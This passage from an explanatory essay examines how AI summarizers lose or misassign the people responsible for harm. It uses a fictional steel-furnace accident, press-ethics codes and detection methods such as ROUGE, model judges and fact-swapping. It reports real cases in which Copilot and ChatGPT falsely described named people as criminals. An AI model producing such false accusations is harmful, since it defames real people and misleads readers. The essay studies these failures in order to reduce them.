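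A second program, which compared names, numbers and quotations instead of wording, recognized 81 to 91 percent of the rewrites. However, the models had been told to keep every name and number. Rewrites that dropped names would give this program less to compare.

The experiment bears most directly on misassignment, where a text names the wrong actor as responsible. If one article wrongly says that Cole refused the repairs and two sites reword it, a model may treat the three as independent sources that agree. Omission could spread in a similar way. If ten sites rewrite Tarn Steel's press release and one newspaper bases its article on the incident report, a chatbot will find ten accounts that name no decision-maker and one that names Lund. Metales and colleagues tested only claims that the reports stated, so it is unknown whether a model would treat the ten articles that name no decision-maker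 as evidence against the eleventh.

### What people do, and an experiment nobody has run

People also lose information when they retell the news. Melumad, Meyer and Kim analyzed data from 11,000 participants, according to Penn Today's article on how information gets distorted. As stories passed from person to person, facts gave way to opinion and the tone became more negative, as the American Marketing Association's *Playing the Broken Phone Game* (2022) also reports. People who retell a story negatively might keep the culprit in it for longer than people who retell it politely, or they might blame the wrong person more forcefully.

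Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Content Biases in Transmission Chain Experiments*, gave an early version of ChatGPT material from experiments on people and found that it favored some of the same kinds of content that people do.

Acharjee and colleagues compared models and people more directly, using chains of five summaries of 50 to 60 words each. The models' chains generally preserved the original meaning better, but this doesn't show that models are better at keeping responsible actors. One of the measures is entailment, which a summary can satisfy without naming anyone. Another adds up −p log p for each fact, where p is the probability that the fact survived. This term is zero both when a fact certainly survives and when it is certainly lost, so a summary sure to omit Lund would score the same as one sure to include him.

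An experiment that did track them could begin with 200 incident reports about invented people, with every act and its actor marked. Models would send each report through three kinds of chain:

- ten paraphrases in a row
- the four rewrites from incident report to search answer
- direct rewrites of the original report into each of those four formats, at the same lengths

People would write a smaller set under the same instructions. After every step, annotators who could see the original report would record whether each act remained and whether its actor was named, described more vaguely, missing or wrong.

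The main result would be the share of actors present after one step who are still present after the next. If that share stayed at 95 percent from the first paraphrase to the tenth, the simple formula would be right. If it began at 85 percent and soon rose to 99, most of the losses would occur in the first rewrite. Comparing the chain with direct rewrites would show how many actors were lost through repeated rewriting and how many would have been lost anyway for lack of space. Each chain should run several times, since a single loss could be due to chance.

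## When is it right to leave the name out?

A summary can rightly leave out a name when the source doesn't establish who acted, or when naming the person would do more harm than good. Neither reason usually justifies leaving out the act or the person's role. If Helen Marsh deserves anonymity, the summary can say "a manager overrode the alarm", which withholds her name but still tells readers that somebody in charge made a decision.

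People can disagree about particular cases even when they share a definition, as Park and colleagues did over which changes a narrator's perspective excused.

### What makes an omission erasure

Liu and colleagues define erasure as playing down a target in an output that should reflect certain knowledge, compared with an alternative that does less to repeat an undesirable pattern. The table applies the definition's six components to their police example and to the press text about the furnace.

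| Component | Meaning | Police summary | Furnace press text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what disappears | The officers' part in the death | Lund's and Marsh's decisions |
| Object of analysis | Where to look for the erasure | "He then died in an officer-involved shooting" | "Furnace 2 was kept running despite an alarm, and an unrepaired valve failed" |
| Base knowledge | What the text should reflect | The news article | The incident report |
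| Background conditions | Patterns the text should not repeat | News media playing down police violence | Unclear |
| Alternative | A version that repeats them less | "police officers shot and killed him" | "Peter Lund twice refused to fund valve repairs, and Helen Marsh kept Furnace 2 running despite an alarm" |
| De-emphasis | How the text plays down the target | "Died" needs no killer, and "officer-involved" leaves open who fired | A passive omits Marsh, and "unrepaired" omits Lund |

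The police summary meets the definition if the article reported that officers fired. Critics have long objected to this kind of wording, and experiments show it makes readers blame the officer less.

The furnace text is harder to classify because erasure requires a pattern. It would count as erasure if Tarn Steel's press office had left its directors out of earlier accident statements, or if accident summaries usually blamed equipment rather than managers. Without such a pattern it wouldn't, although its actor recall is zero either way. The pattern can concern a single person. Liu and colleagues give the example of a meeting summary that omits the contribution of an employee whose coworkers routinely overlook them.

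Being left out harms that employee but benefits Lund. Omitting him harms the crew, whom readers may blame for running the furnace, and the families of the dead workers. Liu and colleagues cite a similar argument that leaving colonial states out of colonial history harms Indigenous communities by shifting agency onto them.

None of the six components covers good reasons to withhold a name. An alternative that named the culprit could count as better even if the culprit was 15 years old. A finding of erasure therefore identifies a harm, but someone still has to weigh it against the harm of naming the person.

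### Suspects, children and private people

The German Press Council's *German Press Code* (2017) allows the press to identify a suspect or perpetrator only if the public's legitimate interest outweighs that person's interest in protection. Editors must consider, among other things, the strength of the suspicion, the seriousness of the allegation, the stage of the proceedings and how well known the person is. As a rule, they may not identify anyone under 18. Later reports on an old conviction should normally omit the name to help the offender return to society.

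Switzerland's public broadcaster, SRG SSR, has a similar rule. Under its *Editorial Guidelines*, journalists generally make both suspected and convicted offenders unidentifiable, with exceptions for public figures and cases of overriding public interest. The Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014) gives American reporters more discretion. Under the code, they should "consider the implications of identifying criminal suspects before they face legal charges", take particular care with juveniles, and recognize that private people have a greater right than public figures to control information about themselves.

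Decision-makers have the weakest claim to this protection. The German code generally presumes a public interest when the alleged crime is connected with the person's office or function, or conflicts with it. Lund could refuse the repairs only because he was operations director, and Marsh could give her order only because she ran the plant. If their decisions led to criminal charges, an editor would have a better reason to name them than to name a crew member accused of stealing copper wire.

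The German code also requires any anonymization to be effective. "The operations director of Tarn Steel" would not be effective, because anyone can look up who held the job. "A senior manager" protects Lund but puts every other senior manager at the firm under suspicion too.

Naming an accused person can also identify the victim. If a summary of the Cagliari case named the man, his neighbours would know who his former partner was. Writing "A man allegedly raped his former partner" avoids this and still makes clear who allegedly did what.

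When people dispute who did something, leaving out the names is a poor way to be fair. Suppose Cole and Marsh accuse each other of silencing the alarm. Summarizing this as "The alarm was silenced" hides the dispute. A summary can report it in ten words: "Cole and Marsh each say the other silenced the alarm." Under the German code, journalists should likewise present unconfirmed reports as unconfirmed. If nobody knows who silenced the alarm, the summary can include that too.

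Whether a summary needs to name the actor depends on its purpose. A surgeon needs to know where a bullet entered but not who fired it. Staff deciding whether the patient can safely go home, however, may need to know that the patient's husband fired it. An engineer studying how the furnace valve cracked doesn't need Lund's name, unless the question is why a worn valve was still in use.

### Reporting without blame

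Safety investigators have another reason to leave out names, since people who expect punishment may not report their mistakes. Under the European Union's (2014) law on reporting civil aviation incidents, the only purpose of reports is to prevent incidents, "not to attribute blame or liability". The European Union's *Regulation 2010/996* (2010) sets the same aim for accident investigations. According to a summary, *Regulation 996/2010 on the investigation and prevention of accidents and incidents*, this regulation protects the anonymity of people involved in an accident but also requires investigators to pass relevant safety information to manufacturers, airlines and maintenance firms.

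Investigators can avoid blaming individuals and still help prevent accidents only if they keep the person's role and actions when they remove the name. Other plants that read "The plant manager ordered the crew to continue after the alarm" learn that a manager can override an alarm, so they might give crews the right to refuse. "The furnace was kept running after the alarm" could also describe a crew that hadn't understood the alarm, which would call for training instead. A model that removes the manager from a blame-free report makes the report less useful for prevention.

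Naming one employee can also hide a failure of the whole organization. In March 2011, an electric furnace exploded at Carbide Industries in Louisville, Kentucky, killing two workers and injuring two others. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Draft Final Report on Carbide Industries Explosion* (2013) attributes the explosion to the company, which had failed to investigate similar but smaller incidents over many years while deferring crucial maintenance. The Board's *Carbide Industries Case Study* (2013) lists "normalization of deviance", the gradual acceptance of unsafe practices as normal, among the key issues. A summary that blamed whoever was on duty would misrepresent this finding.

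The fictional inquiry into the Tarn Steel explosion is different because it attributes each decision to one person. If it also found that the firm had neglected maintenance for years, a summary should include that finding alongside Lund's refusals. But a model shouldn't turn his refusals into a vague failure of "safety culture" that the inquiry never found.

### When a model names the wrong person

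Martin Bernklau reported on German courts for years. When he entered his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, it described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widows. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, these descriptions fit defendants in cases he had covered. Copilot also gave out his address and phone number. Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but it failed because no real person counted as the author. After a data protection official contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared, but they returned a few days later.

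In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), the computer scientist Simon Thorne suggests that the model associated Bernklau with the crimes because his name had appeared so often near words about crime. This is plausible, but Thorne infers it from how language models work in general, and nobody has tested it. German press practice may also have contributed, though nobody has tested that either. If Bernklau's articles withheld the defendants' names, as the German code often requires, his byline may have been the only full name next to the crimes.

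Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself. It answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and been sentenced to 21 years. None of this had happened, but the answer gave the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. The privacy group noyb, which filed a complaint over the case with Norway's data protection authority, describes it in *AI hallucinations* (2025) and argues that OpenAI broke the European requirement that personal data be accurate. By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web when users asked about people, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer.

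Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed a bribery scandal, said that ChatGPT described him as having been convicted and jailed for it. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese overview of five such disputes, reports that his lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error but that he never sued.

These three errors occurred in answers to questions about a person or an event, not in summaries of text the user had supplied. In a fourth case, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a gun-rights foundation's lawsuit, and it falsely replied that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), ChatGPT accurately summarized the passages Riehl pasted in but went wrong when he gave it only a link.

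One case can't establish a rule, but this one fits the results from ReTold-2k, where judges found almost no role reversals in summaries of complete articles. The risk of accusing the wrong person is a good reason for a model to withhold a name when it has no source text, but a much weaker reason to leave Lund's name out of a summary of a report that names him.

### Do privacy and defamation make models avoid names?

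Developers have restricted what their chatbots say about certain people. In an earlier case about a public figure's false date of birth, OpenAI told noyb that it could not correct the information and could only block it on certain prompts. heise online reports that, according to OpenAI, such a block would affect everything about the person, including what is true. Nieman Lab reported that Microsoft gave Copilot a prepared answer explaining that Bernklau was innocent.

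These measures protect people who have complained, and they apply when someone asks about those people. A block could also remove a person's name from a summary of a supplied document, but neither report describes this happening. Developers' concerns about privacy or defamation may make models drop names from summaries more generally, but this is conjecture.

But companies do face legal pressure over what their models say. In July 2026, Google failed to end a lawsuit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who says its models falsely accused him of sexual assault, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The judge has not yet decided whether Google is liable. A German court has already held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, but the company is challenging that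 ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is also suing Google over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing the firm. Wolf River claims it lost $24.7 million in 2024 as a result, 報新聞 reports.

Someone a chatbot falsely accuses may sue, while a reader whose summary left out Lund has no obvious legal claim. Developers may therefore have more to fear from a wrong name than from a missing one. Training that penalized accusations more heavily than omissions could make a model reluctant to name anyone.

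But developers have other ways to reduce the risk. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in the Walters case. (The Nieman Lab article wrongly says that Walters had won.) Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the court found no defamatory statement because Riehl had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors and did not believe the answer. The court also found no negligence, and Walters admitted that he suffered no actual damage. The judge gave OpenAI credit for its warnings and its efforts to reduce errors, neither of which requires a model to leave out names.

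Legal caution is also a poor explanation for the losses in ReTold-2k. The same models dropped the doer far more often in stories than in summaries, although an accusation carries about the same legal risk in both. In the Cagliari story, replacing "he" with a conversation gave the man little extra protection, since readers could still tell who the police suspected.

Researchers could test the legal explanation by giving models two copies of the furnace report, identical except that one says Marsh has since died of an unrelated illness. In English and American law, the dead generally can't be defamed. If models named her more often when summarizing that copy, caution about defamation would be a likely reason, because her decision would be equally important to the accident in both.

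### Keeping the source's names and doubts

A simple default would be for a summary to identify people as specifically as the source does, and to keep its level of certainty, unless the user asks otherwise. If the report names Lund, the summary would too. If the report calls him "a director" or says he "allegedly" refused the budget, the summary would be no more specific or certain. The table applies this default to three invented sources.

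| Source | Loses the actor | Loses the source's limits | Follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegation: "Prosecutors say Peter Lund refused the repair budget. He denies it." | "The repair budget was refused." | "Peter Lund refused the repair budget." | "Prosecutors accuse Peter Lund of refusing the repair budget, which he denies." |
| Court finding: "The court found that Helen Marsh ordered the crew to continue." | "The court found that the crew had continued." | "Helen Marsh killed two workers." | "A court found that Helen Marsh had ordered the crew to continue." |
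| Leaked memo: "Lund has turned down the valve money again." | "Funding for the valve fell through again." | "Lund turned down the valve money again." | "According to a leaked memo, Lund turned down the valve money again." |

Removing Lund's name from the allegation doesn't make the summary more cautious. "The repair budget was refused" states as fact that somebody refused it, which the prosecutors haven't yet proved. If a headline is too short for both the name and the denial, the name should be cut first. "Prosecutors accuse steel director over repairs" doesn't name him, but it still makes clear that this is only an accusation. Under the American code, "neither speed nor format excuses inaccuracy".

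The rule forbids adding "allegedly" to the court finding, because the word would suggest that nobody had yet decided the matter. The rule works less well when the judgment is old. Someone reading a summary for private purposes may need the name of a person convicted ten years ago, but a German newspaper publishing the same summary would normally have to leave it out. The newspaper can ask the model to omit the name, but its editors have to remember to do so.

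The leaked memo is the hardest case. Its writer expresses no doubt about Lund, but the memo could be forged or mistaken, so the summary must attribute the claim to the memo. The memo may also name the engineer who warned about the valve. A reporter investigating the firm needs that name, but if the summary reached Tarn Steel, the engineer might lose their job. The German Press Council forbids journalists to reveal an informant's identity without explicit permission. Before sharing the summary, the reporter should have the model replace the engineer's name with "an engineer" and keep Lund's.

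The German code gives only limited support to the objection that a summarizer should be more cautious than its source. The concern is that a tabloid may call a suspect a killer before the trial, and a model that repeats this spreads the damage. Under the code, journalists who pass on another outlet's advance report and name the outlet may generally rely on it, but they must not shorten it or add to it in a way that gives the story a new slant and harms someone.

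The objection is right that the summary shouldn't present the tabloid's accusation as fact. But the model can write "the newspaper calls Lund a killer, although his trial has not begun", which adds caution while keeping both the accusation and Lund's name. If the model has evidence that a court later acquitted him, it should add that separately and say where the information comes from. Without such evidence, changing "Lund refused" to "Lund allegedly refused" would add a doubt that isn't in the source.

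The objection is stronger for summaries that go straight to the public, such as news alerts or AI Overviews. Their readers haven't chosen how much the summarizer should reveal, so the company that publishes them has to decide in advance. It could withhold the names of children and of private people facing an unproved accusation while still reporting what they allegedly did. It would need a much stronger reason to withhold the name of an official accused of misusing public office.

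The rule also preserves vagueness that a reader might want removed. If an article mentions only an "officer-involved shooting", a summarizer can't properly write that police killed the man, because he might have fired the shot himself. The summarizer can add eight words, "it is unclear from the article who fired", so that the reader knows what to look for elsewhere.

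## How can the loss be detected and prevented?

The most dependable way to find a missing actor is to list who did what in the source and then check the output for each item. Most automatic checks skip the list, so a text can pass them even if it no longer identifies who gave an order. Several techniques might prevent the loss, but researchers have tested few of them on texts that identify people responsible for harm.

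### Three checks on one rewrite

Suppose a model rewrites the furnace passage like this:

> On the night of 3 March, Furnace 2 kept running although its pressure alarm had sounded. Peter Lund, operations director of Tarn Steel, had twice refused to fund repairs to the relief valve. The valve failed, the furnace burst and the blast killed two workers.

Helen Marsh is missing. The furnace keeps running, but nobody orders the crew to keep it running.

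Word-overlap scores count the words that an output shares with a reference text. One of the most common, ROUGE-1, is usually twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The reference is normally a summary written by a person, but the original passage can stand in for one here. It has 54 words, the rewrite has 45 and they share 44, so the score is 88/99, or 0.89 out of 1. Compare a paraphrase that names both decision-makers:

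> On 3 March, plant manager Helen Marsh told staff to keep using Furnace 2 despite a pressure alarm. Operations director Peter Lund had twice turned down money to fix the relief valve. The valve gave way and the furnace exploded, killing two workers.

This version has 44 words and shares 30 with the original, so it scores only 0.61. Anyone choosing by ROUGE would pick the version without Marsh. ROUGE scores can also differ from readers' ratings of real summaries. In *Key-Element-Informed sLLM Tuning for Document Summarization*, Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024) compared several systems' summaries of everyday conversations. GPT-3.5 had the lowest ROUGE-1 score (0.27) but the highest ratings from human readers.

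Claim-by-claim fact checking covers only the claims in the output. A checker would split the rewrite into statements such as "the alarm had sounded" and "Peter Lund refused the budget" and look for support for each in the original. Every statement would pass, and the checker would miss that the rewrite left out Marsh's order. Some ReTold-2k stories passed a check for contradictions in the same way.

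A count of passives finds none in either text, since "Furnace 2 kept running" is active.

Some newer checks compare meanings instead of words. They use an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes one such model, trained to react to changed facts. It gave a football summary a similarity of only 0.45 to its article because the article contained further details, although experts had rated the summary fully consistent. A low score therefore can't show whether a text has left out Marsh or only a trivial detail. The model gave 0.89 to another summary that had the right names but made corrupted claims about one of the players. Experts rated that summary 2 out of 5 for consistency. A rewrite that attributed Marsh's order to Lund could likewise score high because the names match.

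Counting names has a different weakness. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) treats an entity as omitted if it appears in the reference summary but not in the output. Lund's absence therefore counts as an omission only if the reference names him. An output that says only "Helen Marsh manages the plant" would still get full credit for Marsh.

### Asking a model what is missing

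A more flexible option is to give another model both texts and ask whether anything important is missing. The best evidence on how well this works comes from medicine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) copied notes from medical consultations, removing, adding or altering one fact in each copy. They tested whether eight designs of model judge rated the changed note below the original. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges' results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but from 0.50 to 0.63 for missing facts.

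Rewording the question and combining several votes did not make the model judges usable. Fox and colleagues report that physicians in an earlier experiment caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the difficulty with omissions seems specific to model judges. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) also found that models could not reliably tell complete medical answers from incomplete ones. Llama 3.3 70B did somewhat better than chance on one set of answers and no better on another.

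Fox and colleagues got better results when they had a model list the facts in the consultation and look for each one in the note than when they asked it whether anything was missing. With separate steps for listing and checking, this method flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of intact notes. A single prompt for both steps flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of intact notes.

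At these rates, a check for rare losses would still be unreliable. In ReTold-2k, an actor vanished from 1.4 percent of summaries, or 14 in 1,000. If the single prompt worked as well on news as on medical notes, it would find about 5 of those 14 and wrongly flag about 61 other summaries, so only one flag in 13 would be right. A list restricted to acts and actors might do better, since it is shorter and more specific than a list of every medical fact, but it needs its own test.

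### Measuring actor recall step by step

Researchers can use the same kind of list to measure actor recall.

1. **Extract the acts.** Write down every harmful act or decision in the source, with its actor. Semantic role labeling, a technique for working out who does what to whom in a sentence, can produce a first draft. As *RELATIO* (2021) explains, a sentence may have no agent. If the rest of the source doesn't supply one either, the act leaves the list, because the output has no actor to lose.
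2. **Match them in the output.** Look for the same act, whatever its wording. "Turned down money to fix the valve" matches "refused the repair budget".
3. **Resolve pronouns and titles.** Work out whom "she", "the plant manager" or "the company" refers to, using the whole output and then the source.
4. **Classify each act.** The actor is kept, demoted or deleted, or the act itself is omitted. Record a wrong actor separately.
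5. **Compute the share.** Divide the number of acts that survive with an identified actor by the number on the list.

Take the fictional inquiry report with five acts, and suppose a model summarizes it like this:

> In November Tarn Steel refused to pay for repairs to the relief valve, which then passed an inspection without being tested. On 3 March, after a supervisor had silenced the alarm, the plant manager, Helen Marsh, told the crew to carry on.

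| Act in the report | Wording in the summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lund refuses the budget in June | None | Omitted |
| Lund refuses it again in November | "Tarn Steel refused" | Demoted |
| Webb passes the valve untested | "passed an inspection untested" | Deleted |
| Cole silences the alarm | "a supervisor" | Demoted |
| Marsh orders the crew to continue | "she told the crew" | Kept |

Actor recall is 1/5 if only names count, treating "she" as a name because it clearly refers to Marsh. It is 2/5 if job titles also count, and 3/5 if the company's name counts as identifying Lund too.

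The sentence "Tarn Steel refused" uses metonymy, the use of one thing's name for something connected with it, as in "the White House announced". It counts as a demotion here because the source report says that Lund made the decision. Software can't tell that from the summary alone, so the annotators need a rule requiring them to check the source.

Extraction errors are harder to notice. *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling* (2026) charts the roles that human annotators marked but its own system and an older one missed. Such errors would distort the results most if the software missed the same background clauses that summaries tend to drop. Suppose a source has 100 acts with a stated actor and the software finds 80, mostly in main clauses. If the output keeps the actor for 72 of these, actor recall appears to be 90 percent. If it keeps the actor for only 6 of the 20 acts that the software missed,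 the true figure is 78 percent.

People also have to agree on whether acts such as Lund's refusals belong on the list. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of medical details without guidance, the models' agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.18). With a written rubric, kappa reached 0.66, although the models and details also differed. A rubric for accident reports could include every decision that the source links to the harm, which would cover Lund's refusals.

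Repetition also makes deletions harder to detect. In the notes that Fox and colleagues used, about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and neither of their methods could reliably detect a deletion if the fact remained elsewhere. Similarly, a summary might omit Marsh from its account of the night but mention her order under "Recommendations". An annotator should count her as demoted rather than deleted, and so has to read the whole output before classifying the change.

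Model judges will disagree about some of these cases, as they did in ReTold-2k. Park and colleagues made each judge cite evidence from both texts for every distortion it reported. If judges had to do the same here, a person could settle many disputes by reading the two cited sentences.

### Swapping a fact and ranking what matters

COVERAGE-TRACE, the fact-swapping method that Karkehabadi and colleagues published in November 2026, looks for omissions without asking a judge. Let ℓ(S | X) be the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word) that a language model gives to summary S after reading source X. A researcher replaces one fact to make an altered source X′ and calculates

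Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

Suppose the altered furnace report says that Ruth Hale gave the order. The summary "Helen Marsh ordered the crew to continue" should become much less probable, so its Δ is large. The summary "The furnace was kept running" fits both reports equally well, so its Δ should be close to zero, which suggests that it omits the actor.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contained a chosen fact, and the other omitted it or made it vaguer. They report AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random summary with an omission as more suspicious than a random summary without one, where chance is 0.5. With one swap per fact, four small models scored from 0.713 to 0.779. Averaging up to three swaps raised the range to 0.764–0.825, while the best method that only compared texts reached 0.640.

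Much of that success came from wording. Replacing a phrase with a synonym can also make a summary less probable without changing the fact. After the researchers subtracted this effect, AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. These figures are best compared with the single-swap scores, not the higher averages, but even that comparison is inexact because four pairs had no usable paraphrase.

The target facts were mainly quantities, qualifications and reasons for decisions, and none was an actor. The method worked best on quantities (0.888 for one of the models), and names are similarly specific, so it might detect deleted names well. Demotion would be harder to detect. In one of the failures, the full summary said "two years" and the other said "several years", and the method ranked them in the wrong order. Replacing "Helen Marsh" with "the plant manager" is a similar loss of precision. The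 method also requires access to a model's probabilities, and someone has to choose which fact to swap.

*OmitEHR*, the system for hospital summaries, makes that choice automatically by separating salience (whether a fact belongs in the summary) from coverage (whether the summary includes it). A small model ranks every sentence in the patient's record by salience. A language model then checks whether the summary covers each of the top 100, and the system shows clinicians the sentences it doesn't cover.

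Two clinicians reviewed ten of these sentences for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them confirmed 56 percent as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28 percent. When a general language model judged salience instead, the figures were 33 and 7 percent. Each summary took under 20 seconds to check and cost between 3 and 13 cents. The test doesn't show how many omissions the system missed, because the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per patient to find out.

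For responsible actors, the separation is useful but the coverage rule is too lenient. *OmitEHR* treats a source sentence as covered if it supports a claim in the summary, even if it adds a detail that the summary lacks. "Peter Lund refused the repair budget" supports "the repair budget was refused", so the system would probably not flag the missing name, though it could catch a summary that left out the refusal entirely. A version for accident reports would need to check the act and the actor separately, and could put every act with a stated actor on its list instead of learning from old summaries which acts are important.

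### Putting the perpetrator back

In this group, only Minnema and colleagues designed and tested a remedy specifically for perpetrators, using Italian news about femicide. They had models rewrite sentences so that readers would hold the killer more responsible, without changing the facts. They prompted GPT-3 and trained mBART, a smaller multilingual model. They gave one version of mBART details of the case, such as the names of the victim and the killer, their relationship and the weapon.

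Four people rated, out of 10, how much responsibility rewrites of 50 sentences placed on the killer and how similar the rewrites were to the originals.

| Model | Killer's responsibility | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, told to concentrate on the culprit | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| GPT-3 with ten randomly chosen examples | 2.1 | 8.2 |
| GPT-3 with carefully selected examples (better of two sets) | 3.6 | 8.0 |
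| mBART | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| mBART with case details before the sentence | 4.5 | 3.6 |

The results are modest. The version with the highest responsibility score changed the content most, and GPT-3 with selected examples best balanced the score against preserving the content. This is a pilot study, since the four raters came from the researchers' circle. Both models are also now old.

It also shows how such a rewrite can add false blame. In one sentence, a speaker asked how people were supposed to feel "when there have been two deaths". GPT-3 added to the quotation that a man had caused both deaths by killing his ex-wife and then his new partner. In fact, the man had killed his former partner and then himself.

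GPT-3 was given only the sentence, which didn't identify who died. A model repairing a summary can use the whole article instead of guessing. Repair should also have a narrower aim than the one Minnema and colleagues set. If a summary reads "the furnace was kept running", the repair should restore Marsh's order as the report describes it, whether or not readers then blame her more.

### Prompts about roles and moral language

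The simplest remedy is a prompt that asks for the actors: "For every harmful act or decision, say who did it, as specifically and with as much certainty as the source does. If the source does not say, write that it does not." Without the last sentence, a model told to name someone may invent a culprit. Startari proposed a similar prompt but reported no results from it.

*Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025) comes closest to a test. GPT-4o wrote summaries about one person or organization in a news article, then used each summary to decide whether the article presented that entity as a protagonist, an antagonist or an innocent party. It was right 69 percent of the time with neutral summaries, 95 percent with summaries that mirrored the author's judgments, and 93 percent with the full article.

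The neutral prompt included an explicit request for the entity's involvement and actions, so asking about someone's role doesn't guarantee that the summary will convey how the article portrays them. But the test included heroes and victims as well as culprits, and it measured portrayal, not whether the summaries still identified who did what. A summary can state that "Peter Lund refused the repair budget" without revealing that the author condemns him. The other prompt instructed GPT-4o to emphasize harmful actions if the author was critical. The resulting summaries were slightly easier to classify than the articles themselves, perhaps because they exaggerated the criticism.

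Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) examined a similar trade-off more closely in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*. They tested five methods for keeping a journalist's morally charged words, such as strong condemnations, in summaries of up to 200 words, using 60 news articles. Crowd workers and media experts rated Llama 3 70B's summaries from 1 to 5 for how well they preserved the article's moral framing. For each method, the last column gives the share of expert comments complaining that the summary used moral language where the article was neutral.

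| Instruction to the model | Crowd | Experts | Complaints of added judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the article | 3.15 | 2.83 | 2.6% |
| Preserve its moral framing | 3.22 | 3.46 | 14.3% |
| List the moral words, then keep them | 3.20 | 3.67 | 23.4% |
| Keep the words that human annotators marked | 3.33 | 3.71 | 16.7% |
| Keep the words that a trained classifier marked | 3.40 | 3.96 | 2.4% |

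The classifier version did best with both the crowd and the experts, and it added hardly any judgments. When the model made its own list, the crowd noticed no clear improvement and the experts complained most often. The model's list was also much less accurate than the classifier's. A prompt that asks a model to list the responsible actors before summarizing might fail for the same reason, so a list prepared by a separate program or a person may be safer.

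In tests by Liscio and colleagues, the three methods that gave the model a list of words kept about three times as many quotations as a plain summary. This could help preserve an accusation made in a quotation, as long as the summary also names the speaker. The study did not test whether summaries still identified perpetrators or decision-makers, and a summary can keep the word "slaughter" but omit the army that carried it out.

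Another risk is false certainty. Belem and colleagues found that models changed how certain a claim sounded in 44 to 75 percent of their rewrites of scientific findings as news, compared with 24 percent for news written by people. Scores for similarity of meaning stayed high, so they did not reveal these changes. A prompt that requires the model to name who was responsible might make such changes more common, so any test of such prompts should record certainty as well as actor recall.

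### Training models to keep names

Ryu and colleagues tried to fix omission by training Llama 2 7B to summarize texts with markers around important names and one key sentence. For conversations, they marked the kinds of entity that appeared often in human summaries, including people. When a conversation named people, the human summary also did so 84 percent of the time.

On a set of news articles, the model trained with the new method included more of the entities found in human summaries than the same model with ordinary training. An automatic score for relevance rose from 0.770 to 0.805, but the score for factual consistency fell from 0.933 to 0.923. For conversations, relevance improved much less. Three English teachers rated summaries of 20 conversations and gave the new method 4.35 out of 5 overall, compared with 4.18.

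The summaries of conversations were about three words longer, an increase of 16 percent for short conversations and 10 percent for long ones. The number of names doesn't always rise with length. In *VoxSumm* (2026), a test of summaries of spoken news, the two models that wrote longer summaries than the human reference usually included more named entities. But with some prompts, Gemma 4 12B wrote shorter summaries than the reference and included a similar number.

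To train for actor recall, researchers would have to mark "Marsh ordered the crew to continue" as a single unit and reward the model only when it keeps both the person and the act, which the consistency training for political bias doesn't do. Marking names alone doesn't protect the link between the two.

### Edits to accept and sources to open

When a model polishes or softens a text, the writer can often keep the people responsible named in it better than an automatic check can, if the changes are easy to see. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to suggest separate edits within sentences instead of rewriting a whole argument. The training rewarded edits that kept the meaning, read fluently, followed human editing patterns and made the argument more appropriate for a discussion.

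After training, 67 percent of the model's edits passed all three quality tests, up from 54 percent. Without this training, 62 percent of GPT-5's edits passed. Human raters gave the trained model's edits 4.41 out of 5 for similarity in meaning, compared with 4.29 for the untrained model and 3.13 for an earlier system that rewrote whole arguments.

The benefit shrank when the model edited its own output repeatedly. Over 11 rounds, the share of arguments that a classifier considered appropriate rose by 24 percentage points, but an automatic measure of similarity to the original fell by 0.24 on a scale where 1 means identical. Raters still ranked the final version first for overall quality 82 percent of the time, so readers can prefer a text that differs greatly from what its author wrote.

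Ziegenbein and colleagues warn that such tools could police people's tone and recommend that a person review every suggestion. They did not count how often rewriting removed named actors. If a tool showed each edit to the furnace worker's complaint separately, the worker could accept "instructed" for "ordered" and reject the change from "Marsh told me to shut up" to "I felt that my objections were not fully heard". A worker who accepted all the suggestions at once would remove Marsh from that sentence.

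For summaries, links to the source could serve a similar purpose. If "Furnace 2 was kept running" links to the sentence about Marsh's order, a reader can find out who was responsible. But if the summary never mentions the repair budget, it has no sentence that could link to Lund's refusal. A reader would need a list of what was left out, like the one that *OmitEHR* gives clinicians, with entries such as "Not in this summary: Peter Lund refused the repair budget in June and November." The list could appear beside the summary without counting toward its length. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers would use the links or the list to find a missing decision-maker.
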